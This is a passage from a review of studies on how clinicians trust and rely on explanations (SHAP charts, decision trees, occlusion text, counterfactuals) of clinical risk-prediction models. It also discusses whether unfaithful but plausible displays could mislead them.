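Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real cases, first without the model and then with it. The model's prediction was shown for every case, and the explanation for half of them. The researchers matched the two sets of cases for complexity and the two groups of clinicians for expertise, and each case appeared both with and without the explanation. The explanation made no significant difference to the clinicians' trust in the prediction, which they rated on a seven-point scale (p = 0.82).

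Seeing the explanation may have changed clinicians' assessments slightly. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation judged it more likely than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). This was the only significant result among the researchers' five comparisons between the explanation and the prediction alone, and it was barely significant. For patients who did not have coagulopathy, the explanation made no significant difference. None of the clinicians changed what they planned to do next.

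Kyrimi and colleagues offer several reasons for the lack of effect. The clinicians were very experienced, the cases mostly matched their expectations, and trauma teams take some standard actions whatever the predicted risk. The explanation also added little to what they already thought. In 71% of responses, it included at least half of the findings the clinician had already named as important. One participant found the tool reassuring when it agreed with their prediction.

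Participants found the first step useful but the third too wordy. One asked whether a lactate level of 4.5 would count against the prediction and 4.6 would support it. A clinician could read the answer directly from a decision tree, because it displays its cut-offs.

The study's main limitation is that it included only cases the model had predicted correctly, so it cannot show whether the explanation would also have pushed clinicians towards a false alarm.

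### Paths compared with other formats

| Study | Compared with a bare prediction? | Included wrong predictions? | Rated trust? | Where the display came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | No | Yes, number not reported | Yes | No link to a model described |
| Bergomi and colleagues | No | Yes, half | No | Surrogate trees |
| Kyrimi and colleagues | Yes, but for written steps | No | Yes | The model itself |
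| Pace and colleagues | No | Clinicians judged displays only | No | A simplified version of the model |
| Jin and colleagues | No | Participants judged mock-ups only | Interviews only | Mock-ups with placeholder content |

Trees seem to suit some clinicians, especially those who already think in flow charts, and small ones can be easy to follow. But they have no consistent advantage over other formats. Doctors trusted highlighted text about as much as a tree and preferred it more often, and the Pavia clinicians rated SHAP higher and took less time with it. Chu and colleagues' table only organised information in rows, so their experiment doesn't compare trees with risk-factor charts.

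The prostate cancer model's developers claimed that tracing a patient's path helps build clinicians' trust. None of these five studies tested that claim, because none measured clinicians' trust in the same prediction with and without a drawn path. The studies also didn't compare a path the model had followed with a plausible one it had not, or report separately how a path changed clinicians' acceptance of right and wrong advice.

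## What happened when clinicians were shown risk factors

Unlike drawn paths, risk-factor charts have been tested directly by several research teams, who compared clinicians' responses to a prediction with and without the chart. The results conflict. In one experiment, clinicians trusted the tool more and followed its advice more closely when they saw SHAP values. In another, a chart of the model's weights made no difference to general practitioners (GPs).

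### Blood orders with three kinds of advice

Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each patient vignette, the clinicians made a decision, saw a tool's advice and decided again. The advice came in three versions: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a written clinical interpretation. Every clinician used all three versions, each with six vignettes, and the researchers varied the order.

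The researchers measured acceptance using weight of advice and trust using the Trust Scale Recommended for XAI, both described earlier. They also asked clinicians how satisfied they were with the explanation and how usable they found the tool.

| What clinicians saw | Weight of advice | Trust (8 to 40) | Satisfaction with the explanation | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 25.7 | 18.6 | 60.3 |
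| Result and SHAP | 0.61 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 68.5 |
| Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation | 0.73 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 72.7 |

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood and the tool recommends 6. At these average weights, she would order 4.0 units after seeing the result alone, 4.4 after seeing it with SHAP, and 4.9 after seeing it with both SHAP and the interpretation. Hur and colleagues emphasise the interpretation, which raised acceptance above both other versions, but SHAP accounted for about half of the total rise in weight of advice and 60% of the rise in trust.

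The jump in satisfaction between the first two rows means little, because the scale is for rating an explanation and clinicians who saw only the result had none to rate.

The usability questionnaire shows that an explanation can change a clinician's impression of the whole tool. Agreement that the system was too inconsistent fell from 2.49 out of 5 with the result alone to 2.02 with SHAP and 1.84 with the interpretation. Confidence in using the system rose from 2.75 to 3.30 and then 3.49. Clinicians rated the three versions almost equally complex, so the extra material doesn't seem to have overwhelmed them.

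Hur and colleagues also found that clinicians' trust, satisfaction and usability scores correlated with acceptance, but the link was weak among clinicians from surgical departments. Their trust rose from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the full explanation, a bigger increase than in medical departments (26.4 to 30.5). But their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not significant, while in medical departments it rose from 0.53 to 0.79. Anyone who saw only the surgical clinicians' questionnaires would have expected a larger change in their orders. There were only about 20 surgical clinicians, so chance may explain part of the contrast with medical departments.

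Senior doctors were the most reluctant to follow a result shown without an explanation. Faculty gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.51 for residents, the doctors still in training. With SHAP, the weight rose to 0.57 for faculty and 0.59 for residents, and with the interpretation it reached 0.73 for both groups. The faculty group was even smaller than the surgical one.

None of the four outcomes shows whether the advice was ever wrong, or whether the final orders suited the patients better than the first ones. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can raise trust and reliance, but it doesn't show whether clinicians relied on the advice appropriately.

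The design may also have exaggerated the differences in the ratings. Even when the order of the versions varies, clinicians who have used the one with a full explanation may rate the bare result lower because they now know what it lacks. Doctors in a hospital would normally see only one version.

### Adding words to a chart

Clinicians saw the interpretation alongside the SHAP values, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the text alone. It also had no control condition with a paragraph of similar length but no useful content. The text may have swayed clinicians because it gave them medically relevant information, or because a tool that writes fluent clinical prose seems more competent.

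Clinicians seem to like charts combined with text. *CHiRPE* (2026) reports clinical experts' ratings of several ways to present SHAP values from CHiRPE, a system that processes clinical text. The experts found bar charts of individual words less interpretable than any of the new formats, and rated charts of symptoms with a narrative summary highest. In 20 written comments, the most common theme was a preference for graphs with text, followed by requests for concise formats such as bullet points.

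A larger experiment suggests that added text raises trust because people feel they understand more. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested charts with and without written explanations from a language model on 128 end users, who may not have included any clinicians. With the text, their average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5, and they felt they understood the charts better. The increase in perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust (0.239 of 0.255 points). The researchers caution that they measured perceived understanding but did not vary it separately, so they cannot tell whether it caused the rise in trust.

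An experiment with medical students, described below, also showed that feeling one understands a chart is a poor guide to actually understanding it. Text does not guarantee trust either, since the trauma clinicians in Kyrimi and colleagues' study also read a written explanation and it did not change their trust in the prediction.

### General practitioners and a chart of weights

QCancer is a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and other risk factors. British GPs can use such estimates to decide whom to refer to a specialist, and UK guidelines set the referral threshold at 3%. A series of studies first measured what GPs did with a risk score alone and then added a chart.

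Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave 157 GPs 20 vignettes of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and stated how inclined they were to refer, then saw the score from an unnamed algorithm and could change both answers. They changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. A GP who already meant to refer a patient can become more inclined to do so, which leaves the decision unchanged.

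The GPs changed few decisions, but the changes were mostly improvements, because they made the decisions more consistent with the referral guidelines. The GPs saw no explanation of individual scores.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) examined how much weight GPs gave to real advice from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, they gave it as much weight as their own judgement, much as the clinicians in the blood-product experiment did when they saw only the result. Earlier research, often on students doing unimportant tasks, had found that people discount advice, especially when it contradicts them. The GPs discounted the calculator's advice much less, and it lost little influence when it conflicted with their own view.

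These results leave open the possibility that an explanation could help. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attempt, a follow-up study in which GPs saw a chart of the relative weights of the patient's features. The chart did not improve their trust in the algorithm or make them more likely to follow its advice. The researchers speculated that the GPs had trouble understanding the chart.

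The bars in this chart came from the model's own regression coefficients, so they gave GPs a closer view of the calculation than SHAP usually can for a random forest. The chart still did badly, which suggests that faithfulness to the model isn't enough to produce trust. It may have failed because knowing that a feature has a large coefficient doesn't help much with a patient whose symptoms the GP has already considered.

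Rago and colleagues cite two other studies that also found no clear benefit over showing the prediction alone. In Wysocki and colleagues' study, users could easily interpret feature charts for COVID-19 risk, but there was no evidence that the charts raised trust or satisfaction. In a vignette study by Nagendran and colleagues, adding such an explanation to a prescribing recommendation did not help intensive care doctors. The positive result from the blood-product experiment therefore shouldn't be generalized to all risk-factor charts.

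### Content against format

The failure of the GPs' chart raised the question of whether different numbers, or the same numbers in words, would have worked better. Rago and colleagues tried to separate the two by explaining QCancer's estimates of gullet and stomach cancer risk in three ways:

- a chart of SHAP values
- a chart of occlusion values, which show how the risk would change if one feature took its value in a healthy comparison patient
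- the same occlusion values written out as sentences

The experiment included 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each person saw SHAP charts for two patients, one low-risk and one high-risk, and one kind of occlusion explanation for another such pair. After each vignette, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they would trust it.

The table gives the estimated difference in rating from the SHAP chart.

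| Occlusion format | Public: understanding | Public: trust | Students: understanding | Students: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | +0.04 | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.57 (significant) |
| Text | +0.80 (significant) | +0.46 (significant) | +0.67 (significant) | +0.23 |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content, and their results for understanding mostly support this. Both groups felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart, but neither felt they understood the occlusion chart significantly better than the SHAP chart.

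The students' trust ratings point the other way. They trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart, even though both were charts, and showed no significant preference for the text. When the researchers compared the two occlusion formats directly, they found no significant difference in trust in either group. (The paper's printed average for students' trust in SHAP charts, 6.73, contradicts its statement that these scored lowest, so the estimated differences are a safer guide.)

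The experiment had no text version of the SHAP explanation because the researchers could not find a fair way to put SHAP values into ordinary sentences. Without that fourth version, they could not fully separate the effect of the explanation method from the effect of the format. They also had no version without an explanation, so the ratings show which explanation people trusted more, but not whether any explanation raised trust in QCancer.

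One of the vignettes describes Joyce Acorn, a fictional 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk at 31.9%. The occlusion text, one of the options people were choosing between, attributes 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite, and subtracts 2.2 for her body mass index. These contributions add up to about 108 percentage points, far more than her predicted risk.

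Each number is correct for the effect of changing one factor alone. If Joyce had no difficulty swallowing, her predicted risk would fall to about 1%, and if she were 40, it would fall to about 3%. The total is so large because occlusion counts joint effects more than once, as in the earlier two-feature example. A patient who reads the text as a breakdown of her risk will be badly misled, yet both groups trusted occlusion explanations more.

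Rago and colleagues also tested whether people knew what the numbers meant. After reading each explanation, participants turned to a new page and tried to choose the correct definition of a feature's percentage from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For occlusion, the correct option closely matched a sentence that had accompanied the explanation, but only about 39% of the medical students chose it. For SHAP, about 24% of them chose correctly. The public did no better than guessing on either.

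Yet the students had rated their own understanding between 6 and 7 out of 10 for all three explanations. Most could find the longest bar on a chart, with 86% correctly naming the most important feature at least three times out of four, but they usually could not say what the bar's length measured. The researchers concede that the question may have been too hard, but they also think the low scores raise doubts about how well people understand such explanations.

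These participants were students with an average age of 22, and practising doctors may do better. But the result somewhat supports the suggestion that GPs ignored the chart of weights because they couldn't make sense of it. It also means a clinician who says a risk-factor display is clear may be wrong.

### More agreement with less trust

Reliance can also rise while stated trust falls. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, asked 121 telehealth providers to diagnose strep throat from a patient's details, symptoms and a photograph of the throat. Each provider judged four patients using the Modified Centor Score, a familiar points score for strep throat, and then four others using an AI.

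The researchers randomly assigned each provider to one of three explanations for the AI's prediction: figures for its general accuracy, bars for four visible signs (redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue), or photographs of similar and contrasting cases. Providers agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score and made more accurate diagnoses. But they reported less trust in the AI and more often wanted an in-person test to confirm the result.

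The two measures of behaviour therefore also gave conflicting results. A provider could accept the AI's diagnosis on the form and still order a test that would make the AI's opinion unnecessary. Agreeing with the AI carried no risk in this experiment, whereas acting on its diagnosis would have put the patient at risk if it was wrong.

Part of the higher agreement with the AI may come from how Gomez and colleagues measured it. The AI classified each patient as positive or negative. The Centor score gave a likelihood of 11% to 17% for the patients who had strep and 5% to 10% for those who did not, and the researchers counted a positive diagnosis as agreement with the higher range. But a provider who reads "15%" will reasonably conclude that the patient probably doesn't have strep, and the researchers would count that as disagreement even though she followed the score.

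Accuracy rose because the researchers made up the AI's outputs and ensured that every prediction was correct, so anyone who followed the AI was right. The providers did not know this, and their caution would have been sensible with a real, unfamiliar tool. The experiment cannot show what they would have done if the AI had been wrong.

The experiment also cannot show what effect the bars had. Every provider who used the AI saw some kind of explanation, so the comparison with the Centor score combines the effects of a new kind of tool, different patients and the later position in the survey. The bars were mock-ups of what SHAP might produce for throat photographs and did not describe a working model, so the experiment tests how providers respond to the layout.

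### More confidence without more accuracy

*AICare* is a system that some Chinese hospitals use to follow patients over time. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested it with 16 clinicians, who assessed either patients with end-stage kidney disease or the risk of preterm birth. The screen plots the patient's risk across visits and shows an interactive list of the factors that most influenced the prediction. A language model adds a written recommendation, and more charts compare the patient with others.

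With the system, the clinicians were more confident in their diagnoses (p = 0.018) and found the work less demanding (p = 0.023). Their accuracy stayed about the same, and they did not save a significant amount of time. Senior clinicians took slightly longer.

The lower workload is useful in itself. Researchers would need to compare clinicians' confidence in right and wrong decisions to judge whether the extra confidence was justified.

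With only 16 clinicians, the study could have missed a moderate change in accuracy in either direction. The screen also combines the list of risk factors with three other features, so the rise in confidence may be due more to the risk curve or the written recommendation than to the list.

In interviews, clinicians said they built trust by checking the system's reasons against the patient's history. Zhu and colleagues report that disagreement with the system did not necessarily reduce trust and sometimes made the clinician think again, provided the system offered plausible evidence. Like any plausibility check, this helps only if the display is faithful to the model.

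### Following part of the advice

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often disagree about how to treat it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians as they thought aloud about real patients with the help of a treatment model called the AI Clinician. The model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

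Explanatory charts made clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not seem to change how often those decisions matched the AI's recommendations.

The think-aloud recordings explain some of the gap. Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and some relied on part of its advice in every decision. Others considered each recommendation and accepted or overrode it as a whole. The fourth group negotiated, following one part of a recommendation and either adjusting another part or delaying it until they had seen how the patient responded.

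A simple count of matches misses this last pattern. Suppose the model recommends a large volume of fluid and no vasopressor, but the doctor would have given little fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor. After seeing the advice, she withholds the vasopressor, gives half the recommended fluid and plans to reassess the patient in an hour. This counts as rejecting the advice, although the advice changed both parts of her plan. An explanation could therefore increase reliance on treatment advice without increasing the number of exact matches.

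*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a finer measure in a randomised experiment with patient vignettes. The researchers place treatments on a two-dimensional grid and compare how often clinicians with and without the AI choose the treatments it mentioned, neighbouring treatments, and the rest. Experts also rated the quality of the treatments, so the researchers can tell whether the advice moved clinicians toward better or worse ones.

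Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately had no such ratings, because they chose sepsis partly for its lack of a known right answer. The explanations raised confidence in the AI, but the study could not measure whether its advice was good. The model is also controversial, and its recommendations often depart from what bedside clinicians understand to be good care. If the advice was poor, the clinicians who took only parts of it may have been the most sensible users in the study.

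### Explanations that doctors only read about

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a survey of 420 US family and internal medicine physicians about a fictional tool called MedAssist. The researchers described the tool to the physicians instead of showing them its output. They randomly varied whether it helped with prescribing an antidepressant or referring someone for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), what it recommended, and how much information the physicians received about it.

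Showing physicians more information didn't change their confidence or their opinion of whether the tool had improved care. In exploratory analyses, it didn't change their trust or their decisions either. The kind of decision mattered more. Physicians in the prescribing scenario were less willing to trust the tool's consistency and relied more on their own examination.

Physicians who had used AI before, or knew a good deal about it, were more likely to say that MedAssist had improved their confidence and their care, but they did not rate the tool as more trustworthy than other physicians did. Kim and colleagues suggest training doctors in AI. However, they did not assign physicians to gain experience with it, so the result may only reflect that physicians who seek out AI think better of their own work with it.

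The response rate and the age of the data limit what the survey can show. Of the 10,000 physicians the researchers sampled, 420 responded, and data collection ended in January 2024. Doctors' experience of AI has changed a great deal since then.

Describing an explanation to clinicians gives weaker evidence about displays than showing them one, whatever the result. When a survey tells doctors that a tool explains its predictions, they have to imagine the explanation, and most will imagine a clear one that makes medical sense. They cannot misread its bars or find an irrelevant factor at the top. Their answers, like those of the acute-care clinicians in the survey mentioned earlier, show how much they value the idea of an explanation.

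The survey suggests that a longer description of MedAssist does little to increase trust. This null result is almost no evidence about whether a chart of a patient's own risk factors would increase it, because general information about MedAssist is the same for every patient and a physician can't compare it with the person in front of her.

Even when asked about explanations in general, clinicians don't always rank them first. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons for trust or distrust, and the researchers conclude that explainability is not a primary way to build trust. Yet the professionals consistently asked for explanations. They may want explanations, much as they want a colleague's reasons, to help with their own thinking.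 If so, they would still want them even if explanations added nothing to trust.

### Small preference studies

Many papers that introduce a new model include a short survey in which a few clinicians say they like its SHAP charts. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heartbeats "increases trust" in the prediction. They all saw the report, so the researchers had no measure of trust without it, and the question was leading. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports favourable ratings from five clinicians, with the appropriate warning that these are not evidence of clinical benefit.

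In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) showed 14 healthcare professionals in Bangladesh three versions of a risk assessment for pregnant women and asked them to choose one for each of three patients. Of the 42 choices, 30 were for written rules combined with SHAP, 10 were for SHAP without the rules, and two were for the score alone. In 55% of responses, the professionals said they would trust the explanations in practice.

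The model's most important feature was a score for access to healthcare in the patient's region. The researchers had created this score synthetically from public data and added it to existing patient records. Yesmin and colleagues take its high rank as a sign that social conditions matter for maternal health. That is plausible, but a synthetic feature is poor evidence for it. The professionals' preference for the display did not reveal this problem.

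## How clinicians check a display, and whether they notice an unfaithful one

In interviews, clinicians describe checking a display by comparing it with their own assessment of the patient. If the listed factors are the ones they would have named, they trust the prediction more.

### Looking for a match

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 German cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. Each saw the same patient's risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, which a random forest had predicted from seven blood measurements. They also saw three explanations of that prediction: a SHAP bar chart, an anchor with two conditions, and a table of counterfactuals, which are changes to the patient's values that would have changed the prediction.

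The interviewers asked open questions about each explanation, including whether it helped participants recognise when to trust the model and when to be wary. The table counts participants who made at least one favourable comment of each kind.

| Explanation | Agreed with own assessment | Helped with trust | Informative about accuracy | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 10 | 11 | 9 | 12 |
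| Counterfactuals | 8 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Anchor | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and said the SHAP chart "matches what I would have guessed at first glance." But ten participants found the anchor too simple or of little added value. The internist already knew what it showed and did not need the AI to repeat it.

Nine participants thought the SHAP chart contained information about the prediction's accuracy. It does not, because the bars add up in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. Some participants may have inferred that the prediction was accurate because the reasons shown looked sensible.

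Two senior cardiologists reviewed the patient's case and the displays for clinical plausibility before the interviews. The participants therefore saw only displays that had already passed much the same check, so the study cannot show how they would have reacted to a chart with an irrelevant factor at the top.

The counterfactuals still drew some medical objections. One cardiologist thought a sodium level in the table was incompatible with life, and warned that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give an inappropriate transfusion. But a counterfactual is easy to check against the model by entering the changed values and running it again.

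### When clinicians look at the reasons

A clinician may not check the reasons for every prediction. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) studied 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The participants thought aloud as they used a prototype that showed three patients' risk of viral failure, in which treatment no longer controls the virus. A LIME chart showed the features behind each risk. The researchers then interviewed the participants about the prototype's usefulness, its explanations and their trust in it.

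Many participants looked first for the viral load and the count of CD4 immune cells, which they already use to judge whether treatment is working. One said they would probably open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern but quote only this participant in support of it.

Opening the explanation only when they disagree with the tool would save doctors time, but it would leave shared mistakes unexamined. Suppose a doctor and a tool agree about 80 of 100 patients and are both wrong about five of those 80. If the doctor opens the explanation only for the other 20, she never sees the reasons behind those five wrong predictions.

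Some participants planned to act on the reasons. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would work on that before the other problems. An unfaithful chart could therefore lead participants to work on the wrong problem first.

The study could not test whether participants would notice an unfaithful chart. The prototype was a static mock-up. Its risk levels were illustrations rather than the forest's output, and the researchers told the participants so.

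### Four combinations of model and display

The invented patient shows why looking for a match tests a display's plausibility and not its faithfulness. Suppose her 46% risk comes from either a sound model that relied on her CRP, oxygen saturation and age, or a faulty one that relied mainly on her arrival by ambulance. In either case, the display may report what the model relied on correctly or incorrectly.

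| | Faithful display | Unfaithful display |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | The chart shows CRP, saturation and age. The doctor trusts a sound model. | The chart shows arrival by ambulance. The doctor distrusts a sound model. |
| **Faulty model** | The chart shows arrival by ambulance. The doctor notices the fault. | The chart shows CRP, saturation and age. The doctor trusts a faulty model. |

The doctor sees the same chart of CRP, saturation and age in two of these situations, one where the model is sound and one where an unfaithful display hides the model's fault. She can't tell which one she is in, however carefully she compares the chart with the patient.

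The fault may not harm this patient, who may well need admission. But suppose the next patient has the same findings and came in her daughter's car. The model gives her a risk of 18% and advises sending her home. A doctor who has seen a long run of sensible charts may be less inclined to question that advice.

How much a match should reassure the doctor depends on how often the display would also match her reading when the model was at fault. If $f$ is the share of predictions that rest on faulty reasons, and the display matches her reading for a share $m_F$ of those and $m_S$ of the sound ones, then

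$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{match})=\frac{f\,m_F}{f\,m_F+(1-f)\,m_S}$$

Suppose 20% of predictions rest on faulty reasons and the display matches the doctor's reading for 95% of the sound ones. If it also matches for 10% of the faulty ones, a match lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 3%. If it matches for 95% of the faulty ones, the chance stays at 20% after a match. The doctor can't learn $m_F$, the match rate for faulty predictions, from the chart, but a developer could estimate it by building known faults into a model and counting how often the display reveals them.

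When a display conflicts with what clinicians know, the model may be wrong or may have found something new. Zhu and colleagues report that clinicians using AICare, a Chinese patient-monitoring system, lost trust immediately when they saw illogical weights. The clinicians also dismissed new insights as artefacts when these had no basis in standard medical logic or outside evidence. This scepticism protects them from nonsense, but could also lead them to reject a genuine predictor that nobody has studied yet.

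These reactions give developers a reason to make displays look sensible. A developer whose chart puts ambulance arrival at the top can retrain the model or just keep that factor off the chart. Clinicians who judge by plausibility could give higher trust ratings after either change.

### An early experiment with misleading explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately paired a faulty model with plausible explanations. Their participants were law students, not clinicians, and the model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime.

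The researchers first asked 47 students which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often wanted it to use prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court, and not to use race or gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of three surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

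| What the students saw | Race and gender shown? | Wanted features shown? | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the wanted features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students were good at rejecting the model when they could see race and gender, but bad at it when a surrogate had replaced those features with others that predicted nearly the same outputs. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent this. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the groups is very large.

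Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead, because it can use a feature that always matches the hidden one. More generally, a misleading surrogate can exist when a simple rule can reconstruct the hidden feature from the others.

One possible remedy is to let users question the explanation. When six other students could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races, only one trusted it. A doctor could similarly ask how the hospital's model treats patients who arrive by ambulance, but she would have to think of that question herself.

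The experiment measured the students' trust, not their decisions, and each student judged a summary of the whole model. A clinician usually sees reasons for one patient at a time, so she has less chance to notice that an important feature is missing.

### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The researchers asked them about trust and explanations in general, then showed them two patient cases from a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will set off a hospital alarm.

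Each patient came with two lists of three factors, produced by two post hoc methods for the same alert. For one patient, the first list put the vital sign that set off the alarm at the top, and the second left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not much concern the clinicians, as long as the alerts were accurate. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said that differing explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. But 12 linked trust to agreement with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred one of the methods because it fitted "my ground truth".

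The clinicians' tolerance of bad explanations is reasonable for this kind of alert. Twelve of them saw the explanation as a prompt to review the patient, which they would do whichever list they had read. But the researchers had chosen only correct alerts, so ignoring a bad explanation did no harm. If an alert had been false, a list of reasons might have helped a clinician recognise that.

The study also doesn't establish which list was more faithful. The researchers judged the lists by whether they named the vital sign that set off the alarm, which is a fact about the patient rather than the model. The model may have predicted the alarm from something else, such as a faster breathing rate hours before a fall in blood pressure. A faithful list would then put breathing rate first and might omit blood pressure. Explanation methods can also disagree because they measure different things about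 the model, so both lists could be correct.

### A readable model and an unreadable one

Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, asked whether practitioners respond better to explanations from a readable model. They recruited 15 practitioners to assess patients for this inflammatory liver disease, and dropped four who had rushed and given uniform answers. The remaining 11, mostly gastroenterologists, saw each patient with an explanation from either a decision tree or a random forest. They rated whether the explanation made medical sense, made the prediction more trustworthy, was easy to understand, helped them judge whether the prediction was correct, and would influence a real decision.

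The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly on any of these ratings. The study had 10 answers about the tree and 14 about the forest, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

The displays were also more alike than the models. Both contained a SHAP decision plot and a written list of factors that raised or lowered the risk. The tree's text added cut-offs from its path, such as HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, above 5.2%. Some of the tree's cut-offs made little medical sense, including those for platelet count and the liver enzyme ALT, but no practitioner questioned them. Babakov and colleagues suggest that the practitioners read only the names of the features and whether they raised or lowered the risk. Practitioners did question the ranking, and one asked why albumin came first.

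The researchers had also made both texts more plausible by listing a factor as raising the risk only if the patient's value was outside the normal range. If the tree had raised a patient's risk because of a normal value, the text would have omitted that reason, so even the readable model's explanation could be incomplete.

Because the practitioners did not prefer the tree, Babakov and colleagues recommend the forest, which was right for 75% of patients in testing, compared with 68% for the tree. The forest's higher accuracy is a real advantage, but the experiment could reveal little about the tree's advantages. The researchers selected only patients for whom both models were right, so practitioners had no wrong predictions to trace to a bad reason.

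Their abstract says that explanations slightly increase the trustworthiness of predictions. The study gives little support for this, because nobody rated predictions shown without an explanation, and most average ratings did not differ significantly from "neither agree nor disagree".

### Judging a tool by its results

Clinicians can reasonably care more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. They could accept a prediction tool on the same basis. Eleven of the 14 Australian clinicians said that repeated use, consistent performance and accurate predictions shaped their trust, and nine mentioned evidence and clinical usefulness. Five of the German participants also emphasised that trust develops slowly through continued use.

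The comparison with drugs supports testing a tool in trials more than relying on personal experience. Suppose a doctor follows the tool's advice to admit the invented patient, who then recovers. The doctor can't tell whether admission helped or the patient would have recovered at home. A trial can answer that kind of question because it has a comparison group.

Clinicians also need to see many cases to learn how often a tool is wrong. A tool that is wrong for one patient in five will make two or fewer mistakes in about a fifth of 20-patient runs, so it could easily be mistaken for one that is right 90% of the time. Quick feedback doesn't always help either. Intensive care staff find out within hours whether a predicted alarm sounds, but if they treat the patient early, it may never sound, and the correct alert will look false. A GP who decides not to refer someone may not learn of a missed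 cancer for months, or ever, if another clinic makes the diagnosis.

A model's good trial results may not last, because the patterns it relies on can change in a way that a drug's chemistry does not. For example, a model that relies on arrival by ambulance could fail when the ambulance service changes which patients it carries. A faithful display would let someone notice that dependence before patients were harmed.

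Information about past results helps only if clinicians understand it. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, presented physicians with 12 invented scenarios about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with simulated trial data and a model's predictions. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed. The presence of validation information may have reassured them more than its content did.

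### Checking against an outside source

A clinician who cannot wait for results may still be able to check a display's content against another source. Atomic fact-checking breaks an AI treatment recommendation into small claims and links each one to a guideline. In a 2026 randomized trial, Adams, Marx and colleagues compared atomic fact-checking with traditional explanations. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, and fact-checking had a large effect on trust.

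Faithfulness to the software's reasoning matters less for this kind of display. If a tool recommends an antibiotic and the guideline supports each claim in its argument, the doctor has grounds for accepting the advice even if the software reached it another way. She still has to consider what the argument leaves out, such as the patient's allergy. Trust ratings can't show whether clinicians opened the guidelines or would have noticed a citation that didn't support its claim.

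Guidelines help less with checking a personal risk estimate. A guideline may confirm that low oxygen saturation is a reason to consider admission, but it won't contain the 46% risk estimated for the invented patient. The doctor would need to know how the model produced that figure, as well as whether the model's reasons agree with medical research.

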